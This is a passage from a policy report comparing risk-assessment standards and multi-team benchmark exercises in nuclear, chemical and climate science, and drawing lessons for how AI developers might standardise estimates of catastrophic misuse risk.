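The rule also ties the scope of the legal duty to the standards. A PRA must cover the accident types and operating modes for which an NRC-endorsed standard existed a year before fuel loading, or a year before each later upgrade. The standard endorsed for conventional reactors covers only plants running at power. The holder of a combined licence therefore has no duty under this rule to model accidents during shutdown until it applies to renew its licence, when it must cover all accident types and operating modes.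 California similarly requires AI developers to describe how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices", but this link between law and standards is weaker because no regulator endorses or edits those practices.

Owners often use PRAs to compare a plant with itself before and after a change, which is easier than comparing two plants. Suppose an owner calculates that a longer diesel outage would raise core damage frequency from 2.0 to 2.1 per 100,000 years. If the model omits some flooding accidents unrelated to the diesels, both figures are too low by the same amount and the increase of 0.1 is still right. But if it understates how often the plant loses outside power, the increase is too small as well. Errors might also cancel when an AI developer compares two versions of its own system, but two developers comparing their systems cannot count on this, because each will have missed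 different things.

### Keeping the standard current

The standard has changed faster than the NRC's endorsement of it. The NRC's list *Power Reactors (Division 1)* still showed the guide's 2020 revision as the latest in August 2025.

| Year | ASME/ANS standard | Regulatory Guide 1.200 |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | First version | |
| 2004 | | First issue |
| 2007 | Separate ANS standard for fires | Revision 1 |
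| 2009 | First addendum to the merged standard | Revision 2, endorsing that addendum |
| 2013 | Second addendum | |
| 2017 | Alternative requirements for earthquakes | |
| 2020 | | Revision 3, endorsing the 2009 text and the 2017 alternative |
| 2022 | Substantial revision | |
| 2024 | Minor corrections | |

The 2022 edition added many supporting requirements, made requirements more consistent across hazards and introduced a section on new methods. It also dropped Capability Category III, which had demanded more than current good practice. ASME/ANS said that Category II already required refined, realistic analysis of the most important risks, and that a standard setting minimum requirements did not need to go further. The 2024 edition expanded two requirements and otherwise made only editorial changes. In March 2025, the NRC said it expected to endorse the 2022 edition in its next revision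 of the guide.

The NRC has begun to rewrite much of its rulebook, following an executive order of May 2025. It finalised a separate framework for advanced reactors in March 2026, according to Nuclear News, and in July it proposed a package that Power Magazine counted as 17 measures. One of these, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would let owners use quantitative risk results to show that a change to a plant is small enough to make without the agency's prior approval. Owners could also change some calculation methods without the NRC review now required, provided they had an acceptable programme for validating their models and quantifying uncertainty. Because the NRC would check less in advance, oversight would depend more on the standard and the peer reviewers.

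The NRC is also still working on what to measure. In August 2026 it asked for comments on *Comprehensive Risk Metrics and Associated Risk Performance Objectives for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026), a draft guide to developing broader measures of a plant's risk.

### Criticisms of the system

Most of the people who write the standards and conduct the reviews come from the nuclear industry. A trade association wrote the review procedure, and in 2024 the four leaders of the standards committee worked for two plant operators and two reactor suppliers. Reviewers must have done this kind of analysis before, which favours people who have worked for plant owners, suppliers or their consultants.

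Defenders can reply that outsiders would miss more, because they would not know how such models usually go wrong. The committee also has to balance different interests and invite public comment, and the NRC edits the result. These protections should be fairly good at stopping analysts from approving their own work, but they are less useful against mistakes that reviewers share with the analysts. Comparing results with those for similar plants may even entrench such mistakes, because an analyst who correctly finds an unusual risk will look like an outlier.

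A more serious objection is that a PRA can meet every requirement and still be wrong, yet the NRC assumes that a conforming one is technically correct. Core damage accidents are too rare for operating experience to settle whether a PRA is right. If each of 100 reactors had a core damage frequency of 1 in 20,000 years, the fleet would average one such accident every 200 years. If the true frequency were ten times higher, the fleet would average one every 20 years, and regulators could easily wait decades before noticing the difference.

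The Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits the effect of errors in a probabilistic risk assessment by treating it as only one input to its decisions, alongside traditional engineering rules such as keeping several independent barriers between the fuel and the public. It also requires plant owners to identify the assumptions that could change a decision and test how varying them affects the results. Analysts can check many of the component failure rates against data, because pumps and valves fail often enough to produce it, but the assessment still omits accidents that nobody has thought of.

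Dennis Bley raised this last problem at a meeting of the NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Future Plant Designs Subcommittee* (2021), which he chaired. The meeting concerned a guide for reactors that do not use ordinary water as coolant. He argued that analysts of a new design should start with a blank sheet of paper when searching for possible accidents, because an existing list biases them toward what is already on it, and should consult the lists afterwards to catch omissions. He thought the standard itself handled this well but was disappointed that NRC staff had not commented on its importance. AI developers who adopted a shared list of scenarios would also be tempted not to look beyond it.

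Finally, the system is slow. The societies issued a trial standard for non-light-water reactors in 2013 and a full one in 2021. The NRC endorsed the full standard in a trial guide in 2022, and the trial period ended in May 2024. In August 2026 the agency reissued the guide as *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Non-Light Water Reactor Risk-Informed Activities* (2026), with minimal changes and still for trial use.

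Between editions, the societies can publish alternative requirements, as they did for earthquakes in 2017, and owners can have new methods reviewed. These routes are faster than waiting for a new edition, but the NRC still took until 2020 to add the earthquake alternative to its guide. Delays like these are tolerable for reactors, which run for decades with fairly few changes, but they would be harder to tolerate for AI because developers release new systems several times a year.

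### What AI would need

AI developers could quite easily copy the form of a nuclear requirement. A hypothetical version might read: "For each important step in an attack, determine the attacker's chance of success with and without the AI system, using controlled trials, simulated attacks, incident records or structured expert judgement." Readers could then see where each number came from, but the requirement would still allow large differences between estimates. For example, Anterola and colleagues' two estimates of the chance of taking over a company's network, 0.60 and 0.084, could both comply.

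The content of an AI standard would be harder to write. A nuclear standard is supposed to record current good practice from public documents, and its writers had decades of assessments to draw on. Stelling and colleagues found no AI safety framework that attached a probability or a severity to a risk model. A committee writing an AI standard today would have to invent much of the good practice it was meant to record, and might lock in the first plausible method. The standard could start by requiring developers to state their baselines, scenarios and assumptions, and become stricter as they published better examples.

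Nuclear reviewers can also compare the risk model with a physical plant. But some requirements do not fit an unbuilt reactor, and the NRC (2016) has separate guidance on which ones applicants can meet. An AI developer assessing a system before release is in a similar position, since it does not know what tools users will connect to the system or what they will find it can do.

The distinction between maintenance and upgrades might still apply to AI. Adding new test scores to an unchanged risk model could count as maintenance, while a system that gains the ability to run laboratory equipment would introduce new scenarios and need a fresh review. Someone would have to define the distinction strictly, because developers in a hurry would have a reason to call every change maintenance.

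AI also has few qualified reviewers. More than 200 people contribute to the nuclear standards committee, but few people understand both AI and a field such as virology. Many who do are employed by developers, which would be reluctant to show their systems and safeguards to direct competitors. The NRC says extensive peer review is particularly important for unusual hazards because analysts have little collective experience with them. Nearly all catastrophic AI risks fit that description, but reviewers also lack experience with these risks, which makes their reviews less reliable.

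Nuclear plant owners accept this work partly because an acceptable PRA can get them more flexibility and a quicker decision from a regulator with the expertise to challenge their assumptions. US AI developers do not need a licence to release a model, so a regulator has much less to offer them in return for a good assessment.

ANS's *Standard for Level 1/Large Early Release Frequency Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2022) also excludes deliberate attacks, such as sabotage and terrorism, which are the only hazards it explicitly leaves out. Attackers look for the weakest part of a safety system and may change plans when the defences improve, so past failure rates are a much poorer guide to attacks than to equipment failures. Most current AI risk models deal with criminals, terrorists or hostile states, and the nuclear standard offers little help in estimating how often these actors will attempt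 attacks and how they will adapt.

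## What happens when several teams estimate the same risk

A peer reviewer sees one team's assessment of a plant and rarely learns what a second team would have concluded. Finding out requires giving several teams the same problem and comparing their answers. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre at Ispra, Italy, began running such exercises in the 1980s. *Insights from the benchmark exercises and impact on methodological development* (Poucet, 1991) summarises four of them, on system reliability, failures that disable several components at once, human error and the course of an accident.

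In an early exercise on system reliability, each team put an error range around its own estimates. Lauridsen and colleagues recall that these ranges were much narrower than the spread of estimates across the teams. Anyone who had read only one team's report would have thought the answer was known much more precisely than it was.

Between 1988 and 1990, eleven teams from several EU countries took part in an exercise on major chemical hazards. Their results differed very widely, but the organisers could not trace the differences to their sources in enough detail, according to *ASSURANCE* (Markert, Nivolianitou and Christou, 2000). The ASSURANCE project, which is the ammonia storage project that Lauridsen and colleagues describe, set out to find those sources and ran from May 1998 to April 2001.

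### Seven teams and one ammonia store

The seven teams came from safety agencies, research institutes, a university and a consultancy in six countries. The plant had a refrigerated tank holding 15,000 tonnes of ammonia, ten smaller pressurised tanks, a ship terminal, a pipeline and a station for trucks. All the teams had the same documents, visited the site once and saw the answers to one another's questions. Each team searched for possible accidents in its own way and calculated the risk both from its own list and from eleven reference accidents assigned to all the teams. Six teams used probabilities. The seventh counted how many independent things would have to go wrong and gave no frequencies.

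Planners near such a plant use risk contours, which join the points where a person who stayed there all year would have a given chance of dying in an accident at the plant. Five teams produced comparable contours for a chance of one in 100,000 a year. Their average radius ranged from 125 to 1,310 metres, so the largest contour enclosed about 110 times as much land as the smallest. The other three were close together, at 530, 545 and 565 metres. The teams were closer on the contour for one in a million, with radii from 820 to 1,676 metres.

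They also estimated how many people an accident with a frequency of one in 100,000 years would affect, and their answers ranged from 20 to 2,000. The Dutch criterion that the organisers used for comparison would have allowed 10, so all the teams that calculated this kind of risk agreed that the plant failed, even though their estimates differed by up to a factor of 100. They agreed partly because the organisers had invented a dense population close to the plant to bring out differences between the teams. With a sparser population, the estimates would have been nearer the limit, and the same hundredfold spread could easily have produced both passes and failures.

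The organisers then looked for the causes, some of which had little to do with judgements about risk. One team assumed that a ten-inch pipe carrying refrigerated ammonia was in use for 20 hours a year, while two others assumed it was in use all the time. That alone makes a more than 400-fold difference. The teams also analysed different lengths of the pipe, from 10 to 900 metres.

So the organisers standardised some of the assumptions. All the teams were to assume that every pipe was 10 metres long and that three of the pipes were in use for 8,000 hours a year. They were also to assume that eight ships and ten trucks called each year, and that two of the ten pressurised tanks were in use. The teams then recalculated their frequencies, still using their own models and failure data. The table gives the highest estimate divided by the lowest, before and after the change.

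| Accident | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-inch pipe breaks | 20,000 | 6 |
| Twenty-inch pipe breaks | 100 | 15 |
| Four-inch pipe to users breaks | 12 | 19 |
| Eight-inch feed pipe breaks | 42 | 26 |
| Pressurised tank ruptures | 26 | 33 |
| Four-inch pipe from pressurised tank breaks | 6,800 | 44 |
| Refrigerated tank ruptures | 100 | 50 |
| Ship's tank ruptures | 250 | 250 |
| Ship's unloading arm breaks or disconnects | 1,400 | 615 |
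| Truck's tank ruptures | 150 | 3,100 |
| Truck's unloading arm breaks or disconnects | 25,000 | 14,000 |

The project's closing summary also gives ratios from 6 to 14,000. It mostly repeats the recalculated figures, so several of its ranges differ from the teams' original ones. It keeps the earlier range for the refrigerated tank, which gives a ratio of 100.

The median ratio fell from about 150 to 44. For the ten-inch pipe, nearly all the disagreement had been about facts that the teams could have settled by calling the plant.

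More facts about the plant could not have settled the teams' disagreement over the truck's unloading arm. One team split the accident into four possible causes: the arm breaks, the truck moves, a flange is defective or somebody connects the flanges badly. Failure databases covered only the first cause, so the team guessed how likely the other three were, and those guesses made up most of its estimate. With ten deliveries a year, that estimate works out to one accident in about 4,800 unloadings, while the lowest estimate is one in 67 million.

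Lauridsen and colleagues call the high estimate exceptionally pessimistic, and without it the ratio would be 40. That estimate could still be the most accurate of the six. Drivers sometimes pull away with the hose attached, and an analyst who leaves out a cause because no database covers it in effect gives it a probability of zero. AI developers would constantly have to decide whether to include such causes, since few steps in an AI-assisted attack have any failure data.

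For the truck's tank, agreeing on the facts widened the spread between the teams' estimates. One team's estimate rose more than 600-fold, from 7.4 per billion years to 4.7 per million years, and Lauridsen and colleagues do not explain why.

The teams also disagreed about what would happen after a release. For a spill from a ship's tank onto water in the least favourable weather, one team estimated that ammonia would reach lethal concentrations up to 65 metres away, while two others estimated 10 kilometres. The teams' assumptions about how much of the ammonia would evaporate ranged from 8% to 60%, and the experiments they relied on did not establish the correct figure.

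The teams interpreted "catastrophic rupture" of the refrigerated tank differently, so they analysed three different accidents. Some assumed that the whole contents went into the air, as if the tank had vanished. Others assumed that the inner steel tank broke but the outer concrete wall kept the ammonia inside, so that only vapour escaped. One assumed that 40% of the roof broke.

A later exercise on a hydrogen filling station shows how hard it is to specify a scenario completely. *Benchmark Exercise on Risk Assessment Methods*, by Ham, Marangon and colleagues, describes how nine organisations from seven countries first used whatever methods they liked. Two groups placed accidents on a grid of likelihood and severity. One found more than 20 in the red zone and the other found none, partly because they had divided the axes differently. The results differed so much that the organisers could hardly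 compare them.

They then defined four leaks in detail, down to the size of the hole and the direction of the jet. For a leak inside the compressor building, the estimated release rates agreed within a factor of two, but the estimated peak explosion pressures ranged from 0.2 to 12 bar. The team with the lowest figure had assumed that the walls would give way early, while the teams with the highest figures had probably assumed strong walls. The scenario specified the room's volume and ventilation rate, but evidently not the strength of the walls, so the analysts had to make their own assumptions about it.

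The teams in the ammonia project agreed more closely on rankings, though not perfectly. In their first calculations, four of the six probabilistic teams ranked an accident at the ship's unloading arm as the most likely. After the organisers fixed the facts, all six did, even though their estimates for it still differed 615-fold. All six had originally ranked the rupture of a truck's tank among the least likely accidents, but in the recalculated figures, the team that had raised its estimate ranked it fourth out of eleven.

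### One method, separate analysts

If teams also share a method, the remaining differences come from how they apply it. Nuclear engineers have studied this for human reliability analysis, the part of a probabilistic risk assessment that estimates how often operators will fail at important tasks. Researchers can observe the events that analysts are predicting, which is rare in risk assessment, by putting real operators in a simulator and counting the failures.

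In *Conclusions on Human Reliability Analysis (HRA) Methods*, Forester, Dang and colleagues report an international study that used a simulator at Halden in Norway. Fourteen crews of licensed operators each went through an easier and a harder version of two simulated accidents, a broken steam generator tube and a loss of the water that feeds the steam generators. Thirteen teams of analysts predicted how the crews would do, using thirteen methods between them. Only one method had two teams using it, so the organisers often could not tell whether a poor prediction came from the method or from the people applying it.

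A follow-up study at a US plant's training simulator tried to separate the two. *Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study* (Liao, Forester and colleagues, 2014) describes nine teams of analysts. Two teams used each of four methods, and the ninth team used a hybrid. The analysts visited the plant, watched a crew in training and interviewed its instructors. They then estimated the probability that a crew would fail at each of several tasks. Four crews of five operators attempted the tasks.

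The organisers obtained data for only four tasks. The last column below gives a simple one-sided 95% bound on the true failure rate, and shows how little we can conclude from such small numbers.

| Task | Difficulty | Crews that failed | True failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response to a loss of cooling water, including the water for the reactor pumps' seals | Very difficult | 4 of 4 | At least 47% |
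| Later task after a total loss of feedwater, followed by a broken tube | Difficult | 3 of 4 | At least 25% |
| Earlier task in the same accident | Fairly difficult to difficult | 0 of 4 | At most 53% |
| Response to a broken tube alone | Easy | 0 of 3 | At most 63% |

For most tasks, two teams using the same method gave probabilities within about a factor of ten of each other. One larger gap arose because a team misunderstood which failure to estimate. SPAR-H, in which analysts rate conditions such as stress and available time, gave less consistent results than the other three methods. Most teams ranked the tasks correctly, with some confusion between the two hardest.

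A factor of ten is still a large difference, and with only two teams per method, the study probably understates the full spread, since a third team's estimate could have fallen outside the range of the first two. The result is consistent with the standard deviation of 0.5 on a base-10 log scale used earlier to illustrate analyst scatter. With that much scatter, two teams' estimates would be within a factor of ten of each other about 84% of the time.

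Many teams underestimated the chance of failure on the hardest task, and four crews are enough to show it. If a team had put that chance at 0.1, the probability of all four crews failing, as they did, would have been one in 10,000. Liao and colleagues attribute the underestimates to shallow analysis of how the accident would unfold, or to wrong assumptions based on interviews with plant staff. Interviews at one plant could mislead teams in the same direction even if they use different methods, and agreement among those teams would then not be reassuring.

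All nine teams rated the same task easiest, but their estimates of its failure rate varied a great deal. Liao and colleagues suspect that analysts have no agreed starting point for a task done in good conditions. The simulator results could not show which estimates were right. Three crews would all succeed 73% of the time if the true failure rate were 0.1 and 99.7% of the time if it were 0.001, so three successes hardly distinguish the two. A PRA would give very different results depending on which rate was right.

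### Why analysts differed with the same instructions

The instructions left many choices to the analysts, and those about timing were among the most consequential. In some methods, analysts read the probability of failure off a curve that falls as operators have more time to spare. When time is short the curve is steep, so a small difference in the estimated time can change the probability a lot. Analysts had to decide which steps in the procedures to count, how long each would take and how much delay to allow for distractions. Several methods gave little guidance on these choices.

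The teams also divided the work into tasks differently. Some gave crews credit for noticing and correcting mistakes, while others left this out because they preferred a cautious estimate. Factors such as stress and complexity overlap, so analysts might record the same problem under different headings, with different effects on the estimate. Crews can get lost inside a procedure, but some teams assumed that a crew needed no further thinking once it had opened the right one, so they missed some of the most important reasons for failure.

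Conscientious analysts sometimes added to the variation by stretching the method, each in their own way, to fit problems it did not cover. Liao and colleagues found that more detailed analysis tended to give a better understanding of the accident but did not necessarily improve the numbers, because the methods had no good way to turn a description of what might go wrong into a probability. An AI developer could easily have the same problem after interviewing experts at length about how an attack might fail.

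Feedback helped at least one team in the Norwegian study. The team, which used a method called ATHEANA, first predicted the crews' failure rates in the broken-tube accidents, and its predictions were usually not a good match. After seeing the results, it adjusted its analysis to the way these crews worked, and its predictions for the loss of feedwater were very close. Forester and colleagues report this for one of thirteen teams, so it is weak evidence, but it suggests that a method improves faster when its users find out how wrong they were. Developers could get this kind of feedback on intermediate steps, such as whether novices with an AI system complete a laboratory task.

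Liao and colleagues thought the US teams agreed somewhat better than the Norwegian study had led them to expect, but they do not attribute this to the methods alone. Some analysts had taken part in the earlier study, most knew its results, and the analysts may have found American crews easier to predict.

### A calculation fixed by law

The Dutch went further and prescribed the whole calculation. Their law forbids new homes and schools wherever an unprotected person would have at least a one-in-a-million chance per year of dying in an accident at a chemical site, so moving the boundary of that area can cost a landowner or a company a great deal of money.

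Written guidance was not enough to make the results agree. The Netherlands standardised its risk calculations in 1994 and issued fuller guidelines, known as the Purple Book, in 1999. *Benchmark risk analysis models* (Ale, Golbach and colleagues, 2002) then compared five combinations of method and software on an invented plant. Consultants still reached significantly different results, according to *Evaluation of the Use of the Prescribed Quantitative Risk Assessment Method* (Uijt de Haag, Gooijer and colleagues, 2013), a study from RIVM, the Dutch public health institute that maintains the calculation.

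In 2006 the government chose one program, SAFETI-NL, a restricted version of a commercial product from the company DNV. In 2008 it made the program and a manual of inputs compulsory. An analyst marks the boundary of the site, enters its tanks and pipes, and assigns each the accidents and failure frequencies in the manual. The manual lists three accidents for a storage tank: the tank bursts, its contents drain out in ten minutes, or they leak through a 10-millimetre hole. The analyst then picks the nearest suitable weather station, and the program calculates the risk. Officials receive the input files and can rerun the calculation, which sometimes reveals that the written report and the files contain different data.

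Uijt de Haag and colleagues concluded that uniformity had increased "substantially". That is very likely true, since the same program with the same inputs gives the same contour. But they give no figures for the spread before or after, and nobody else seems to have published any for the Dutch method.

The results also still depend on the analyst. By 2010 about 190 organisations held a licence, which required one employee to take a four-day course, but the country needed only about 250 assessments a year. Most users therefore had little practice, and the quality of their work varied widely. Because the tool was simple and compulsory, it had drawn in consultants who could operate it but had little experience of chemical plants. By comparison, Flanders, the Dutch-speaking region of Belgium, recognised 23 people in 12 companies as competent to do such calculations.

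Flanders does have measurements from before and after a less drastic reform. Some companies there that had failed to get a permit had another expert repeat the calculation, which gave a much lower risk, and they passed. *New Manual for Risk Calculations in Flanders* (Imbrechts, 2019) describes the trial the government ran in response. Four experts with four different programs analysed the same invented cases in their usual way, discussed why their results differed, agreed on common assumptions and calculated again. The table gives the distance from the installation to the one-in-a-million risk contour.

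| Case | Four experts, before | Four experts, after |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse fire | 88 to 532 m | 200 to 333 m |
| Tank of pentane, a flammable liquid | 56 to 416 m | 56 to 195 m |
| Tank of butadiene, a flammable gas stored as liquid | 30 to 140 m | 32 to 55 m |

The ratio of the largest distance to the smallest fell from 6 to 1.7 for the warehouse, from 7.4 to 3.5 for pentane, and from 4.7 to 1.7 for butadiene, although the experts had already applied their agreements on pentane before they began the butadiene case. Some spread remained because not every program could implement every agreement. Flanders published a manual in April 2017 and has required its use for new permit applications since that August, but experts may still choose their software.

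The warehouse case also shows how much a single shared assumption can matter. Hot smoke rises and carries poisonous gases over the heads of people nearby. Three experts ignored this effect and one included it. In the first calculation, one of the three who ignored it found that the warehouse broke the limit on societal risk, which concerns accidents that kill several people at once. The expert who included it found no societal risk at all.

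The figures in the table assume that the smoke does not rise. When all four experts assumed that it does, the contours shrank and the societal risk disappeared from everyone's results. The experts could agree under either assumption, so their agreement was not evidence of which one was right.

### What fixed values cost

The Dutch manual uses one failure frequency for all types of pressure vessel. A company that inspects its vessels more often, or adds a device to prevent leaks, will find it difficult to get credit for doing so. Users told RIVM that this was an important drawback.

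Many of the values are also old. The authorities collected most of them in the 1980s from data that went back to the 1960s, and did not always record why they chose them. They intended the method to be cautious, but Uijt de Haag and colleagues admit that some historic choices were not cautious.

Because the model includes so few accidents, the calculated risk can stay almost constant over hundreds of metres. A small change in a failure frequency then moves the legal contour a long way while barely changing the risk at any one house. Users may also assume the answer is accurate because the method always gives the same one. Some treated the calculation as a form to fill in and kept default settings that ignored outflow from connecting pipes, even though the program could model it.

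*Risk evaluation in Dutch land-use planning*, a critique in a safety journal, argues that relying on a fixed prescribed calculation itself "presents a risk". It distinguishes relative from absolute uses of the results and says planning decisions should be based on more than the calculated figures.

The Dutch rules have since become stricter. In 2013 a company could still propose a different model if it was relevant to the decision, demonstrably better, well documented and available to competitors. RIVM had received two such requests in five years. It rejected one for lack of information and found the other, a better-validated model of burning gas jets, acceptable if others could use it too. RIVM's *Toepassingsgebied, uitgangspunten en beperkingen van het Rekenvoorschrift Omgevingsveiligheid en Safeti-NL*, a March 2026 note on the method's scope and limits, explains that the regulations now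 allow neither departures from the prescribed inputs nor the use of other software. The government has prescribed version 9.2 of the program since 2025.

Fixing the calculation in law has also made it harder to correct. RIVM puts new findings, for example about how toxic a substance is or how heavy gases spread, into new versions of the manual and the program. The ministry does not always make these versions compulsory immediately, because they could shift the risk contours and leave existing buildings on the wrong side of them. RIVM still advises people to take the latest findings into account, so an analyst may have one figure that the law requires and another that the institute considers better.

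RIVM considers the method suitable for drawing zones uniformly, but not for accurately calculating how much gas or heat would reach a particular building. The calculation assumes that every plant stands on flat, empty ground and that people are outdoors all year without protection. It represents a leak from a rail tank car as a horizontal jet from a 75-millimetre hole one metre up, though in a real accident the car might split underneath.

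Like the US nuclear standard, the calculation leaves out sabotage and terrorism, partly because their likelihood is hard to estimate and can change from year to year with world politics. If a law fixed the frequency of attack in an AI misuse model for five years, the figure would probably be wrong for most of that time.

Standardising the method still benefited the Dutch, whether or not the numbers are right. RIVM explains that one purpose was to move arguments about the method from individual permit applications to the national level. Officials and companies now spend less time disputing each calculation, and there are fewer improvised adjustments that nobody can justify.

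### What each level of agreement bought

| What the teams shared | What they still chose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reference accidents (ammonia store, first round) | Facts about the plant, models, data | Median 150-fold range in frequency |
| Reference accidents and plant facts (second round) | Models, data | Median 44-fold range |
| A method (US operators) | How to apply it | Two teams mostly within tenfold |
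| Most assumptions (Flanders) | Software | Ratio of distances for the warehouse fell from 6 to 1.7 |
| The whole calculation (Netherlands) | Which equipment to enter, and how carefully | Much greater uniformity, by RIVM's account, but no measurement |

These results measure different things, so the rows cannot be compared directly. A range across six teams also tends to be wider than a gap between two. If estimates follow a normal distribution on a log scale, the range across six teams averages about 2.5 standard deviations. On that assumption, the ammonia teams' median ranges correspond to standard deviations of about 0.86 before the organisers fixed the facts and about 0.65 afterwards.

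If two AI developers' estimates had independent errors of those sizes, and one system was three times as risky as the other, agreeing on the facts as well as the scenarios would raise the chance of ranking the two correctly from about 65% to 70%. The gain is modest, but developers would not need a common model to get it, since the ammonia teams kept their own. Developers could agree on how many people have access to a system, or how long an imagined attacker has to work, without settling more contentious questions.

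A shared method or a full set of shared assumptions probably reduces the spread further, and in Flanders it clearly did. These cases offer little evidence on whether it also brings the estimates closer to the truth. Nobody knew the true risk of the ammonia store or the Flemish warehouse. Only the simulator studies could compare predictions with events, and in the US study the clearest failure was shared by many teams.

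## Common scenarios in climate science and for AI

Halfway through the ammonia exercise, the organisers found that their teams were analysing different pipes. Climate scientists avoid most such surprises by fixing the inputs in advance. Since the 1990s, climate modelling groups have run the same experiments on the same input data through the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), and have published their results in one format. Each group keeps its own model. Because they use the same inputs, when two groups disagree about future warming, the difference comes from their models and not from different guesses about emissions. AI developers could similarly agree on scenarios while keeping their own risk models.

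### How CMIP works

A climate model is a computer program that calculates how the atmosphere, oceans, land and ice respond to changes such as rising carbon dioxide levels. The World Climate Research Programme runs the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP) in phases, and the results inform the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments.

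Taking part is fairly simple. As Eyring, Bony and colleagues (2016), in *Overview of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project Phase 6 (CMIP6) experimental design*, explain, a group that joined the sixth phase had to run a few core experiments, simulate the climate since 1850 and follow CMIP's data standards. It could then choose from about 20 specialised projects according to its interests. Dunne, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *An evolving Coupled Model Intercomparison Project phase 7 (CMIP7) and Fast Track*, set out the current core. These are its main experiments:

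| Experiment | What every group does | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Holds greenhouse gases at 1850 levels for about 400 years | How much the model's climate drifts or varies by itself |
| Sudden change | Quadruples CO2 at once, then runs for 300 years | How much the model eventually warms |
| Gradual change | Raises CO2 by 1% a year for 150 years | How quickly the model warms |
| Historical | Simulates 1850 to 2021 | How well the model matches observations |
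| Atmosphere only | Simulates 1979 to 2021 with the observed sea temperatures and sea ice | How well the atmospheric part works when the sea is right |

In one common climate experiment, models simulate an abrupt quadrupling of CO2. The experiment is useful because it isolates one property of a model, and it is too artificial to be mistaken for a forecast. An AI equivalent might give every system the same number of attempts at breaking into the same simulated network.

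CMIP supplies the input data for the historical run, including emissions, volcanic eruptions and land use. It lets each group tune its model and bring it to a stable starting state in its own way.

The organisers also have to decide which step in the causal chain to use as the common input. In earlier phases, they gave every model the same CO2 concentrations for each future scenario. Plants, soils and oceans absorb part of the CO2 that people emit, and models differ on how much. Using the same concentrations removed this difference from the results without resolving it.

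In CMIP7, most scenario runs will start from emissions rather than concentrations, and each model will calculate the resulting concentrations. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, expect this to widen the range of results and consider the wider range a better picture of the uncertainty. When CMIP6 models simulated the past from emissions, their CO2 concentrations for 2014 ranged from 15 parts per million too low to 20 too high, according to Dunne and colleagues. Groups that start from emissions will also run at least one scenario from concentrations, so that researchers can see how much the choice affects the results.

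AI developers would face the same choice. If a reference scenario fixed the number of attacks per year, their estimates would agree more closely but would leave out the risk AI adds by letting each attacker attempt more attacks. If it fixed only the number of attackers, each developer would have to estimate how many attacks its own system made possible. Developers could adopt CMIP's solution and run one scenario both ways.

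### The models that ran too hot

Common experiments let scientists compare models on equilibrium climate sensitivity, the warming that would eventually follow a doubling of CO2. Schmidt and Hausfather's *Hot models and assessed warming* notes that models had long given values between about 2°C and 4.7°C, which closely matched the range that the IPCC drew from all the evidence. In CMIP6, the models ran identical experiments but did not converge, and many gave higher values. Carbon Brief's *How climate scientists should handle 'hot models'* (2022), a guest article by climate scientists, reports that 27% of CMIP6 models had a higher sensitivity than any CMIP5 model, and 18% exceeded 5°C.

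The scientists could not settle the matter by counting models, especially since some share computer code and so are not independent, but they had other evidence. The most sensitive models reproduced past temperatures poorly, and those that researchers tested on the last ice age simulated that period poorly too. In 2020, Sherwood and colleagues combined temperature records, traces of ancient climates and studies of physical processes, and concluded that sensitivity was likely to be between 2.6°C and 4.1°C. The IPCC gave a best estimate of 3°C, with a likely range of 2.5°C to 4°C and a very likely range of 2°C to 5°C.

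The IPCC previously gave every model roughly equal weight, a practice known as "model democracy". For its 2021 report, it used three studies that weighted models by how well they matched the temperature record, together with a simple climate model set to its assessed climate sensitivity. Its projections for 2100 were 0.2°C to 0.7°C below the unweighted average of the models, depending on the emissions scenario.

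This correction covered only global temperature and sea level, so researchers studying local rainfall or heatwaves still had to use the uncorrected models. *Climate simulations* (2022), a comment in *Nature* by the same scientists as the Carbon Brief article, urged them to weigh models against other evidence too. One simple way is to keep only models whose shorter-term response to CO2 falls within the IPCC's likely range of 1.4°C to 2.2°C. This discards about 40% of the models but closely reproduces the IPCC's temperature projections. The scientists would still use the hot models to study unlikely but severe outcomes, because they put the chance that sensitivity exceeds 5°C at more than 5%.

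### Who writes the emissions scenarios

To project future warming, modellers also need to know how much greenhouse gas people will emit, which depends on politics, technology and economic growth. ScenarioMIP, a project within CMIP, writes a set of common scenarios and keeps it small because running each one on a full climate model takes a lot of computing time.

Scenario names have changed with each CMIP generation. CMIP5 used Representative Concentration Pathways (RCPs), which scientists numbered by the extra energy that human activity would trap in 2100, so RCP8.5 meant 8.5 watts per square metre. CMIP6 combined these numbers with the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs), five storylines about population, economic growth and international cooperation, to produce names such as SSP5-8.5. The CMIP7 scenarios have plain names such as High and Medium.

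About 40 scientists began work on the CMIP7 set at a workshop in Reading, England, in June 2023, according to Utrecht University's *New global emission scenarios*. A steering committee then drafted a design, sent it to about 80 advisers, and opened a later draft to comments from any scientist or user. Teams used integrated assessment models, which simulate the economy, energy use and land use together, to turn the resulting, mostly verbal descriptions into numbers. A working group then chose one version of each scenario for climate modellers to use.

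The seven chosen versions each come from a different integrated assessment model, so some of the difference between High and Medium may come from those models rather than from the descriptions. Climate models can still be compared with one another, since they all use the same numbers. The numbers for a single description can also change considerably. Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist and prominent critic of RCP8.5, calculates that total emissions under High fell by about a fifth between a draft and the final version.

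Van Vuuren and colleagues published the design in April 2026, and the first climate model runs took place that spring. ScenarioMIP released the emissions data on 1 September, with initial results expected by the end of the year. In the meantime, Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, has estimated the warming with a simple climate model:

| Scenario | Emissions | Net CO2 in 2100 (billion tonnes a year) | Warming in 2100, with 5–95% range |
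|---|---|---|---|
| High | As high as plausible, with climate policies rolled back | 55 | 3.3°C (2.6–4.4) |
| High-to-Low | High until mid-century, then a rapid fall | −1 | 2.8°C (2.1–4.0) |
| Medium | Policies frozen as of 2025 | 34 | 2.9°C (2.2–3.9) |
| Medium-to-Low | Medium until 2040, then a gradual fall | −9 | 2.3°C (1.7–3.3) |
| Low | Warming likely to stay below 2°C | −9 | 1.8°C (1.3–2.7) |
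| Low-to-Negative | Later cuts, then large-scale removal of CO2 | −25 | 1.7°C (1.2–2.5) |
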